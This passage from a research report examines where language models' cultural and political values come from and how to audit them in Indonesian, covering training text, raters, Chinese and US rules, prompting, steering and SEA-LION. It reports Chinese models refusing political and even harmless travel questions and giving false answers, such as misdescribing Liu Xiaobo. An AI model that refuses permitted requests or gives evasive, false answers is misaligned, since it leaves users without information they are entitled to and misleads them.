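They then compared each pair's error rate with the logarithm of the language's share of websites. Web share accounted for 44% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

This is weak evidence that more text causes more accurate answers, because languages with few websites differ from the others in many ways. Most of those in the study are spoken in poorer countries, and Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers were less similar to those of people in poorer countries. A model that gave American answers in every language would therefore make more errors in Hausa than in German, however much Hausa text it was trained on. The questionnaires also vary in quality. For example,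 the Hausa version uses a word for terrorism where the English version has "crime".

The scoring rule adds to the problem because it is stricter when the survey average is low. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error when the average is 2, but when the average is 8, only an answer of 4 or less does. On questions about whether something is justifiable, 1 means never. Models are therefore charged with more errors, for the same numerical gap, on countries that strongly condemn abortion or homosexuality, and some of these countries probably have little text online. Ethical values were one of three subject areas in which models had clearly higher error rates for languages with little text.

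Hindi and Swahili did better than their share of the web predicted, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to the wide use of English in India and Kenya. If so, English text about a country can partly make up for missing text in its own languages. The researchers left Mandarin out of the main analysis. It had an unusually high error rate, and the Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions.

The study told the model to answer as a citizen, so it measured how well the model imitates a population, not what it assumes by default. The difference between the two GPT models is still informative because the languages and their web shares were the same for both, so the web shares can't explain the drop from 72% to 44%. Some of the drop may be chance, since there were only 21 pairs, but Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added new data and methods for other languages. GPT-4o narrowed the gap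 between languages with little text and languages with plenty by about ten percentage points, partly by making more errors in the languages with plenty.

### Who writes the principles and rates the answers

In post-training, a developer might show a rater two replies to the daughter in Yogyakarta, one that treats the decision as hers and one that asks how her family usually settles such things. Training then makes the model more likely to give replies like the one the rater chose. If most raters live in North America, as they did for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, they may well choose the first reply more often. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, states that most of the "alignment data is in English" and that the company designed its safety measures mostly "with a US-centric point of view".

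Written principles can have the same effect without any raters. Pourdavood matched the survey questions to principles from the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The questions on gender and family correspond to an instruction to choose the response that "most supports equality". That instruction makes no exception for any country or language, so it could produce the uniform advice on gender that both Pourdavood and Piper found. The constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an international document, but Anthropic's staff decided which principles to include and how much weight to give them.

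Asking the public does not necessarily bring in other cultures. In a 2024 experiment that Pourdavood describes, Huang and colleagues drew up a constitution from the views of about 1,000 people, all of them American. The model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the standard version.

Developers often make up for a shortage of examples in smaller languages by translating English ones, and a faithful translation keeps the original's setting. For instance, an English example may tell an office worker to take a complaint about the boss to the human resources department. The translation gives the same advice in fluent Indonesian, although the worker's firm may have no such department and an uncle may have arranged the job. Little direct evidence shows how much this affects values. The closest comes from the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which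 translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the influence of state news. The experiment shows that the language of the examples matters, but not how translated examples affect family advice. A better test would be to train the same pretrained model twice, once on translated examples and once on examples written by local people.

### Before and after post-training

In their authoritarianism audit, Einwiller and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. Such comparisons are rare, and this one was possible because the model's developers released copies from each stage. In post-training, the model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose results a program can check. The figures are percentages of authoritarian answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

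| Stage | Questionnaires | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 43.1 (38.2–48.2) | 24.8 (11.2–48.3) |
| After example answers | 51.3 (47.1–55.3) | 42.9 (26.6–88.6) |
| After better and worse pairs | 51.6 (48.5–54.2) | 34.3 (20.6–66.0) |
| Final model | 52.9 (50.1–55.5) | 30.6 (18.6–62.7) |

Almost all of the rise on the questionnaires came with the example answers. But random answers would score 44.7%, so the pretrained model may have been close to guessing, and post-training may have given it steady positions where it had none. The free-text intervals are too wide to show a trend. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that their results don't point to a strong effect of post-training on authoritarianism. They tested only this model, in English, and the questions had little to do with gender or family advice, which post-training is more likely to influence.

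The manifesto experiment by Weeber and colleagues is better evidence that later training can change a model's positions in several languages at once. However, party manifestos are political texts, while a developer's training examples are mostly about ordinary tasks.

### What Chinese law requires

In China, developers have less choice. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

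Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 and adds detailed safety requirements. According to a summary by the firm Tech Jack Solutions, a developer must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The developer must also keep at least 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these. A model that passes both tests will refuse a specific set of subjects and answer nearly everything else. It is unclear how enforceable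 the stricter measures are, according to the introduction to the English translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The rules also cover training data. A draft standard translated by CSET lists content that violates the core socialist values first among the risks for pretraining and fine-tuning data. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a 2025 enforcement campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web text, while other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. A legal requirement can therefore affect a model through its pretraining data, its post-training or a filter that blocks its answers.

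### Political censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, most of them from 2023. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false or evasive answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

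The researchers checked two explanations other than the law. If Chinese training text were responsible, the models should refuse less in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were less capable or served a different market, they should also refuse more on harmless subjects, but the gap between the two groups was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions.

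That second check is weaker evidence against another explanation, a shortage of training text. Censors have spent decades removing the most sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it would have the least information about the subjects the law restricts. But a model that lacks information is more likely to make something up, as may have happened with Liu Xiaobo, than to apologise and decline. Polite refusals usually come from post-training or a filter.

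ChatGLM was an exception among the Chinese models, with a low refusal rate, and the version tested came out before the Measures took effect. CEIAS's summary of the study omits ChatGLM and gives the Chinese refusal rates as 30% to 60%. ChatGLM's low rate fits the idea that the law caused the other models' refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They make no causal claim because they compared existing models and could not observe the same model with and without the law.

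Models can also refuse questions that aren't about politics. DeepSeek declined when Pan and Xu asked for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest this may have been because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### Neutrality as an American purchasing rule

The United States also makes political demands on models, but only on those the federal government buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. They must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate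 models in the private market.

OMB, the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. They may also ask about training done abroad, changes made to comply with another government's regulations, and, in some cases, test scores in several languages. The answers would help trace a model's assumptions to their source, but vendors give them to the agency, not to the public.

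Current rules differ between agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, mostly removed the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments from its contract clause. Since 19 October 2026, the clause has called for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, though the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". By contrast, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo dated the next day states that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory and supplies model contract language.

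These rules are far narrower than China's. They don't require approval before a public launch or list questions that a model must refuse. They could still affect users elsewhere if a company changes its general model to win federal contracts instead of making a separate version. Deciding what counts as neutral also requires judgment. A model takes a position if it treats systemic racism as either a dogma or an established fact, and the same model may answer a question about ethnic discrimination in Jakarta.

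### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Expected answers | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Predominance of English text | Similar positions in every language, close to those common in English text | One set of principles or raters for all languages |
| Post-training | Similar positions in every language, mainly on subjects the developer cared about | English text that already favours those positions |
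| Text in the local language, including state media | Positions that differ by language | Post-training that works less well in some languages, or translated questions that mean something different |
| Legal requirements | Refusals or official wording on restricted subjects, usually in every language | A company's own caution, or official text in the training data |

Uniform advice on gender could come from either English text or post-training. Labat and colleagues found uniform answers on discrimination but not on family duty, which somewhat favours post-training, because English text should have made the answers uniform on both. But English speakers may write more consistently about discrimination than about whether work should come before leisure, in which case English text could produce the same result.

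Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Piper's models refused borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Developers may have done more safety training in English and French, so the difference need not reflect anything in Hindi or Arabic text.

Companies restrict some answers even when no law requires it, although refusals seem the clearest sign of a legal requirement. According to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, major American models often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic ones. Censored training text can have similar effects. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguished sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy,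 and found signs of censorship in every model tested.

DeepSeek's dismissal of the allegations about Xinjiang could therefore come from news articles in its pretraining data, from raters who preferred the official line, or from an effort to pass the security assessment. Asking the finished model more questions would not show which explanation is right, but comparing it with the same model before post-training might, if its developers have released that version. If the pretrained model already gives the official line, post-training can't be the only source, although the law may still have shaped the pretraining data. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can make that comparison for Claude and ChatGPT.

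## What prompts, steering and national models change

Only the developer controls a model's original training, but other people can still change its answers. A user can add a sentence to the prompt. A company or ministry with its own copy can alter the model's internal activity or train it further.

### Asking the model to play a national

The easiest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Tao and colleagues told GPT models to answer the ten questions behind the cultural map as an average person born and living in a given country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results for 71% of countries and GPT-4-turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57 units, so almost two-thirds of the gap remained.

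The average hides very different results for single countries. These are GPT-4o's distances from one country it came to match well and from four of the five where the instruction did most harm:

| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

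GPT-4o's default answers were almost the same as those Finns gave interviewers, but telling it to be Finnish made its answers less like theirs.

Those models date from 2020 to 2024, but later work has found similarly mixed results. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cultural prompting also works on models with downloadable weights. Software that searches for better prompts can improve the average further but still fails for some countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompts for six countries reduced the total distance for seven of eight models. The match with the United States was the closest of the six both before and after prompting.

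The effect of a cultural prompt also depends on the language it is written in. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) measured how far such prompts moved models towards the United States and China. Prompts in English cut the total distance by 18.7%, but prompts in Chinese cut it by only 4.9%. If the same holds for other languages, cultural prompting helps least when people write in their own language.

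### Playing a person and advising one

Claude's positions hardly changed when the users in Pourdavood's test told it which country they were writing from. This is compatible with the results for cultural prompting because the tasks differ. A model told to answer as a Jordanian has to predict what a Jordanian would say, and the prediction can be checked against the survey. A model advising someone in Jordan has to work out how the user's country should affect its advice. It may mention a local holiday or law without changing its recommendation.

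Models can change their advice when users say where they are from. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage, an eldest child moving abroad and challenging a manager. Two judge models rated how individualist each reply was, from 1 to 5. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to the English prompt made the advice less individualist in all three models. The shift was about 1.2 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.5 to 0.6 for the other two, although the baseline was only ten replies per model.

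Several differences between the studies could explain why the country mattered more here. "I am from India" describes who the user is, whereas a tourist could write "I'm writing to you from India." Many of the dilemmas also concern family duty, and Labat and colleagues found models' answers less settled on that topic than on discrimination. And the two studies scored the replies on different scales.

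Jeripity Venkata's main result is that the advice was still 0.76 points more individualist than the users' societies, but that figure is unreliable. The paper compares advice about arranged marriage, for example, with a survey question it labels Q45, on divorce. In the survey's seventh-wave questionnaire, Q45 is about greater respect for authority, and Q75, which the paper labels as gender roles, is about confidence in universities. If the paper used the data under those numbers, its comparison with national values is invalid, including the surprising finding that Japan is more individualist than the United States. The change in advice when the user names a country doesn't depend on the survey.

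A model may also fail to use what it has inferred about the user in its answer. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, for which each country has a correct answer. They wrote conversations containing clues such as a French shop or a French phone number, then showed the model a picture and asked a question such as what the temperature was. The best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but the models' choice of units improved much more slowly. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models chose the correct units nearly as reliably as they identified the country.

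A model that gives a French user temperatures in Fahrenheit has overlooked the user's background, since nobody objects to Celsius. A model that gives a user in Cairo the same family advice as everyone else may have made the same mistake, but there are other possible reasons. The developer may have trained it to hold one position everywhere, or it may be avoiding the assumption that the user agrees with most Egyptians. Telling the model to consider the user's background before giving family advice would help separate these explanations, because the instruction should correct an oversight but not change a fixed principle.

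Users can also ask separately for other people's views and for advice. The daughter in Yogyakarta could ask what her aunts would say about the job in Jakarta, and then ask for advice. The first answer may still be a caricature of her aunts, but she would at least know that it is meant to describe their views.

### Adding a value to the model's internal activity

Steering changes the model's hidden states (its internal lists of numbers) while it answers, as Schut and colleagues did with a direction from "hate" to "love". *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering with twelve values it calls Chinese Social Values, including harmony, patriotism, freedom and the rule of law.

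C-Voices is a set of 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese. DeepSeek wrote the dilemmas around topics from the *People's Daily*, and graduate students removed the poor ones. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it for something else. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish bring the total to 86,400.

For each value, the researchers ran the paired actions through a model and averaged the hidden states at every layer *ℓ*, once for the actions that uphold the value (μ⁺) and once for those that don't (μ⁻). The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the value vector. They then added it to the hidden state *h* while the model answered new questions:

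$$v_\ell=\frac{\mu_\ell^{+}-\mu_\ell^{-}}{\lVert\mu_\ell^{+}-\mu_\ell^{-}\rVert},\qquad h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. The method changes only the half of the layers where the two averages are farthest apart, and only when the hidden state already points somewhat in the value's direction. This should keep it from affecting unrelated requests.

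The table shows how strongly each model identified with the value-upholding actions in 2,400 held-out dilemmas, apparently on a scale up to 100. The gain from steering is in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
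| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Every score rose, by 5.9 points on average, and the lowest starting scores rose the most. Vectors computed from the Chinese dilemmas also raised scores in five other languages, which is consistent with the manifesto experiment by Weeber and colleagues. Qwen3 8B lost half a point or less on three groups of exam questions testing general knowledge. But the method needs careful tuning, because steering every layer lowered the score, and so did steering much more strongly than the researchers chose to.

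It is less clear that steering made the models' values more Chinese. The alternatives to equality in C-Voices include racial superiority and nepotism, and one alternative to justice is trading money for power. People in most countries would reject these, which may be why the unsteered models already scored so high. The twelve values are also China's official core socialist values, and the study did not survey Chinese people on whether they would have chosen these values.

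A steering vector's meaning depends on the examples used to create it. In one dilemma, a county governor must choose between tourism and protecting the landscape. Building the resorts counts as upholding freedom, on the grounds that local government should be free to choose its own path. Mistral 7B rated this action 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. A model steered with such examples might become more likely to support the autonomy of county governments without becoming more likely to support a daughter's freedom to take a job.

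Steering requires access to the model's weights, so users of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it themselves. An organisation that runs an open model can steer it without its users being able to tell.

### Choosing a target in a named situation

To bring a model closer to a community's values, developers first need a description of those values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides one in Re³Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The dataset addresses what a remedy should aim for but doesn't test one.

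Participants filled in standard values questionnaires and then chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, once based on their own views and once based on what they thought their community expected. They wrote more than 6,000 answers in total.

A participant's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a particular situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over the four countries, conformity ranked above self-direction on law and rights, but far below it on personal life choices. A model adjusted to match a country's overall conformity score could therefore give the wrong advice on both.

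Similar answers can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared about accuracy, and the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. A model that had learned only their shared conclusion could not predict what either would say about a true report that causes a panic.

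Yao and colleagues also compared the participants with models told to play members of each community. Cultural prompts brought the models closer to the real people, but the simulated communities were less varied than the real ones. The models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they valued themselves, and they matched adults under 45 better than older ones.

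The differences between countries in this dataset are probably larger than in ordinary life, because a model filtered the questions and participants then kept only those they rated as culturally distinctive. Even so, differences between demographic groups within a country were nearly as large as those between countries (0.31 versus 0.35 on the study's measure), so "Singaporean values" is still too broad a target for many questions.

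### Building on another country's model

The most expensive remedy is to build a national or regional model. A developer can train one from scratch and choose all the text it learns from, although a small language may not have enough text for a training set. The developer can instead start from a base model, an existing model made by someone else, and train it further on local text, adding to what it has already learned.

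SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from the national programme AI Singapore, takes the second route. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* presents it as an alternative to Western-centric AI. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that one version of SEA-LION v3.5 was built on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma, and that two other Southeast Asian families, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, also build on open models. SeaLLM 3 changes only a small set of internal units linked to a particular language, leaving most of the original model unchanged.

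Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025) announced a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in November 2025. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Qwen3 had been trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), and the new version added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. The added text is only about 0.3% as large as the original, but its effect is greater than that share suggests, because what a model learns last tends to influence it most. Even so, Alibaba selected nearly all the text the model was trained on.

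Another version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, also uses a Qwen model. But the models described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (September 2026) start from Nemotron 3, from the American company NVIDIA. The programme has built on both Chinese and American models within about a year.

### What SEA-LION inherits

According to the v4.8 report, AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The model therefore fits less text in these languages into the same number of tokens and may learn less from each added text.

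NVIDIA's influence continues into post-training. As SEA-LION answers practice requests, training shifts its choice of each token towards those favoured by a larger NVIDIA model, called the teacher. AI Singapore then merges the result with one of NVIDIA's models. Its local instruction data remain part of the training, but much of the standard for a good answer comes from the American teacher model.

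On AI Singapore's own test suite, SEA-HELM, the larger v4.8 model scored 63.4, compared with 49.3 for its NVIDIA counterpart. Its cultural score rose from 48.8 to 67.9 in Indonesian and from 53.1 to 71.7 in Filipino. The smaller model improved less consistently. Its cultural score in Thai was 49.0, below the 50.7 and 65.6 of the two NVIDIA models of the same size.

Most of the cultural tests cover how local things and customs relate to each other. The Filipino score also draws on KALAHI, a test that Filipino speakers helped design, in which a model has to respond appropriately to a situation Filipinos might face. KALAHI comes closer to testing values, but none of the suite's eight categories compares the models' positions on governments, borders or obedience, so the scores can't show whether those positions changed.

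A SEA-LION model built on Qwen may well have kept some of Qwen's politics. Qwen3 Max passed none of Ko's questions about Taiwan, and text in Indonesian or Tamil probably contains little that would change such answers. But this is an inference, and further training can change political positions, as it did when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a few thousand scripted news articles. Asking Qwen3-32B and the SEA-LION version built on it the same questions about Taiwan and family duty would show how much survived.

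### Does local ownership bring local values?

A locally owned model's values depend on where its training text and its standards for a good answer come from, and on which government backs it. Supporters of national models often assume that local ownership is enough to make those values local.

Only part of the text that AI Singapore added to v4.8 in further pretraining comes from the region. The added text includes instructions in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, but also mathematics, code and sentences paired with their English translations. It has no dedicated Filipino component, although the later post-training examples include Filipino. AI Singapore chose this structured material over ordinary web text to protect the model's reasoning ability, but mathematics problems are unlikely to teach a model how families in Surabaya care for a widowed mother.

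Training on more web text would not necessarily bring a model closer to what people think either. The results of Waight and colleagues suggest that where the press is less free, a national model trained on more local text could reflect more of the government's view of itself. The law may also require the model to reflect that view.

Hiring local raters would help less than one might expect. Yao and colleagues examined why people preferred one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the reply's values came up in 11.4% of the participants' comments, while helpfulness came up in 55.7%. Indonesian raters who only pick the better of two replies would therefore mostly teach a model to be helpful. To teach it their values, they would have to say which considerations should take priority, as the participants in Re³Culture did.

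A model described as local may still be foreign to many of its users. Singapore's National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION, whose tests cover seven languages, most of them spoken mainly outside Singapore. To a user in Jakarta, it is a foreign government's model built on an American or Chinese one. It may still serve that user better than the original model, since its developers test it with material from native speakers. But Indonesians have no more say over its assumptions than over ChatGPT's.

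A programme that owns its model can decide how to build and test it. AI Singapore can change its base model, commission more Filipino text or add political questions to its tests, and an Indonesian programme could do the same for Indonesia. Whether that model reflects what Indonesians value depends on whom the programme consults.

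## How to audit a model in one language

To identify assumptions about family, religion and the state in a chatbot's answers, an Indonesian university or newspaper would have to test it in Indonesian. Some researchers doubt that the usual tests would reveal much. If reversing the order of the answer options changes a model's response from agreement to disagreement, the test may have measured only noise.

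### How much the answers move

An early demonstration, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The test has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. The paper found that ten of twelve earlier studies had pressed models to choose an option. Without that instruction, four of the ten models it tested never chose one, and even the model that chose most often gave no choice for about a quarter of the statements.

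They then varied the wording for two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5's response to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral was agreement when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" but disagreement when it asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5's majority position changed on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23. Every change was from agreement to disagreement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement.

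Those models date from 2023, but somewhat newer ones had similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the options and varied whether the model answered with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Some measurements were much more fragile than others. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770 on the study's measure) but almost none on power distance (0.015).

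Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They too got unequal values when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries. Post-training may have taught the model to say that all lives are equal, so the neutral answers don't prove that the unequal ones were meaningless. But a report that gave only one result would be misleading.

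In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) told five models to answer the ten questions behind the cultural map as a married 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They used four formats: the survey's options, the same options reversed, a request for a clear stance in free text, and an invitation to comment freely. They scored how closely each model's answers matched the country's from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. For Germany, with prompts in English, reversing the options raised Mistral Large 2's score from 56 to 66 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 89 to 75. The free-text formats usually matched the countries better, but ten questions are too few to show which format is best. The published Bengali scores are unreliable because, for all five models, the scores for three of the formats repeat the English scores for a different format,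 which looks like a copying error.

Perhaps the most damaging evidence concerns questionnaires that include statements for and against the same trait. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 such questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree more with one set of statements agree less with the opposite set, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82, but among models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. A high score for obedience might therefore mean only that a model tends to agree.

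### What stays stable

Averages over many wordings can be much more reliable than single answers. Amayuelas and colleagues split the ten neutral texts for each model, language and topic into random halves and checked whether the halves gave similar results. Averaged over all 11 models, the scores for each language and topic had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean no measurement noise. For one model in one language on one topic, the figure was only 0.40. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how the reliability *r* would change with *k* times as many wordings:

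$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If new wordings behave like the old ones, using six times as many would raise 0.40 to about 0.80. An auditor who wants to describe one model's position on one topic would therefore need about 60 wordings. Johnson also found, when building a benchmark from the World Values Survey, that single prompts were unstable and sets of paraphrases were more reliable.

Rankings of models can also be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and counted how often each model chose the more secular or less obedient one. The average share was 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. But the rankings were more similar than expected by chance across roles, topics and temperatures, and between English and Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first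 or second in each role, although T-lite moved from 19th to 4th.

A stable ranking may reflect the order of the answer options rather than the assumptions being tested. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular option they counted came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tended to choose the second option would look secular in every role and in both languages. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and the models tested.

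Option order doesn't always matter much. When Einwiller and colleagues reversed the options in their questionnaires on authoritarianism, the models' rates in the two versions correlated at 0.93. But the questionnaire results did not predict what the models wrote on request, so an audit needs answers that are both stable across wordings and similar to those the model gives in ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any conclusion to the kind of use tested.

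### Naming the population and writing the items

Suppose an audit of Indonesian takes adults under 35 in Java's cities as its population. Indonesia's national survey sample is too broad for this audit, although Rystrøm and colleagues reasonably used the national sample for Danish. The auditors could filter Indonesia's sample by age and place, but the smaller group would make the estimates less certain.

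People from this population should supply the situations. The auditors might ask a hundred of them to describe a recent disagreement with a parent, a religious teacher or an official, then write the items in Indonesian from these accounts. They should also include some World Values Survey questions in the official Indonesian wording, because people have already answered them. Rewording these questions can add noise. Didenko and colleagues report that when Nguyen and Ahmad restored the survey's original wording, the noise in their least stable item fell from 1.45 times the signal to 0.95.

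Each topic needs several kinds of item, since a model may endorse a principle but ignore it when giving advice.

| Topic | Survey statement | Request for help | Factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family duty | Adult children have a duty to care for ill parents | A man in Surabaya asks what to do about his widowed mother, who can't live alone | What does Indonesian law require of adult children whose parents need support? |
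| Religious authority | A believer should follow a teacher's ruling without being convinced by it | A woman's religious teacher has told her to leave her job at a bank, and she asks how to decide | How does the state treat religions outside the six it officially recognises? |
| Political legitimacy | A governor may rightfully inherit the office | A student wants help with a speech on whether Yogyakarta's governor should be elected | How did western New Guinea become part of Indonesia? |

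The factual questions can reveal what a model leaves out. An answer about western New Guinea might mention the 1969 vote for integration without saying that only about a thousand selected representatives took part. Readers can check for that detail whatever they think of Indonesia's claim to the territory.

### Translating the items

Auditors should also run the same items in English and in a third language, such as Spanish. If the model advises more deference to parents in Indonesian than in English, the third language helps show which of the two is unusual. The Spanish answers might resemble the English ones, or the English answers might differ from both the Spanish and the Indonesian ones.

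A translated question is equivalent to the original if it has the same meaning and force. The Indonesian word *durhaka* describes a child who gravely wrongs or defies a parent, and it carries moral and religious weight. It can be translated as "disobedient", but that word also describes a child who won't tidy a bedroom. A model might therefore call a child disobedient but not *durhaka*, even if its view of family duty is the same in both languages.

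Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language, catches some errors. Amayuelas and colleagues used it on their 1,770 translated phrases. Two translation systems returned the exact original for only 46% and 63% of them, but many of the differences were harmless, such as "supporting" coming back as "in favour of". Two separate kinds of checks both flagged 124 phrases, most of them short words that set the stance of a request. An error in one of these words could turn a request for one side of an argument into a request for the other. Back-translation can also miss a real problem, because the second translator may unknowingly correct it. A translator who sees "disobedient" in a sentence about an adult son and his mother may restore *durhaka*, which hides the fact that the English was too weak.

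A stronger check is to have two people independently translate the items into English and run both versions. Suppose average answers on a five-point scale differ by 0.3 between the two English versions, and the Indonesian answers differ from both by about 0.4. Most of the apparent language effect could then come from word choice. If the two English versions differ by only 0.05, wording is a much less likely explanation.

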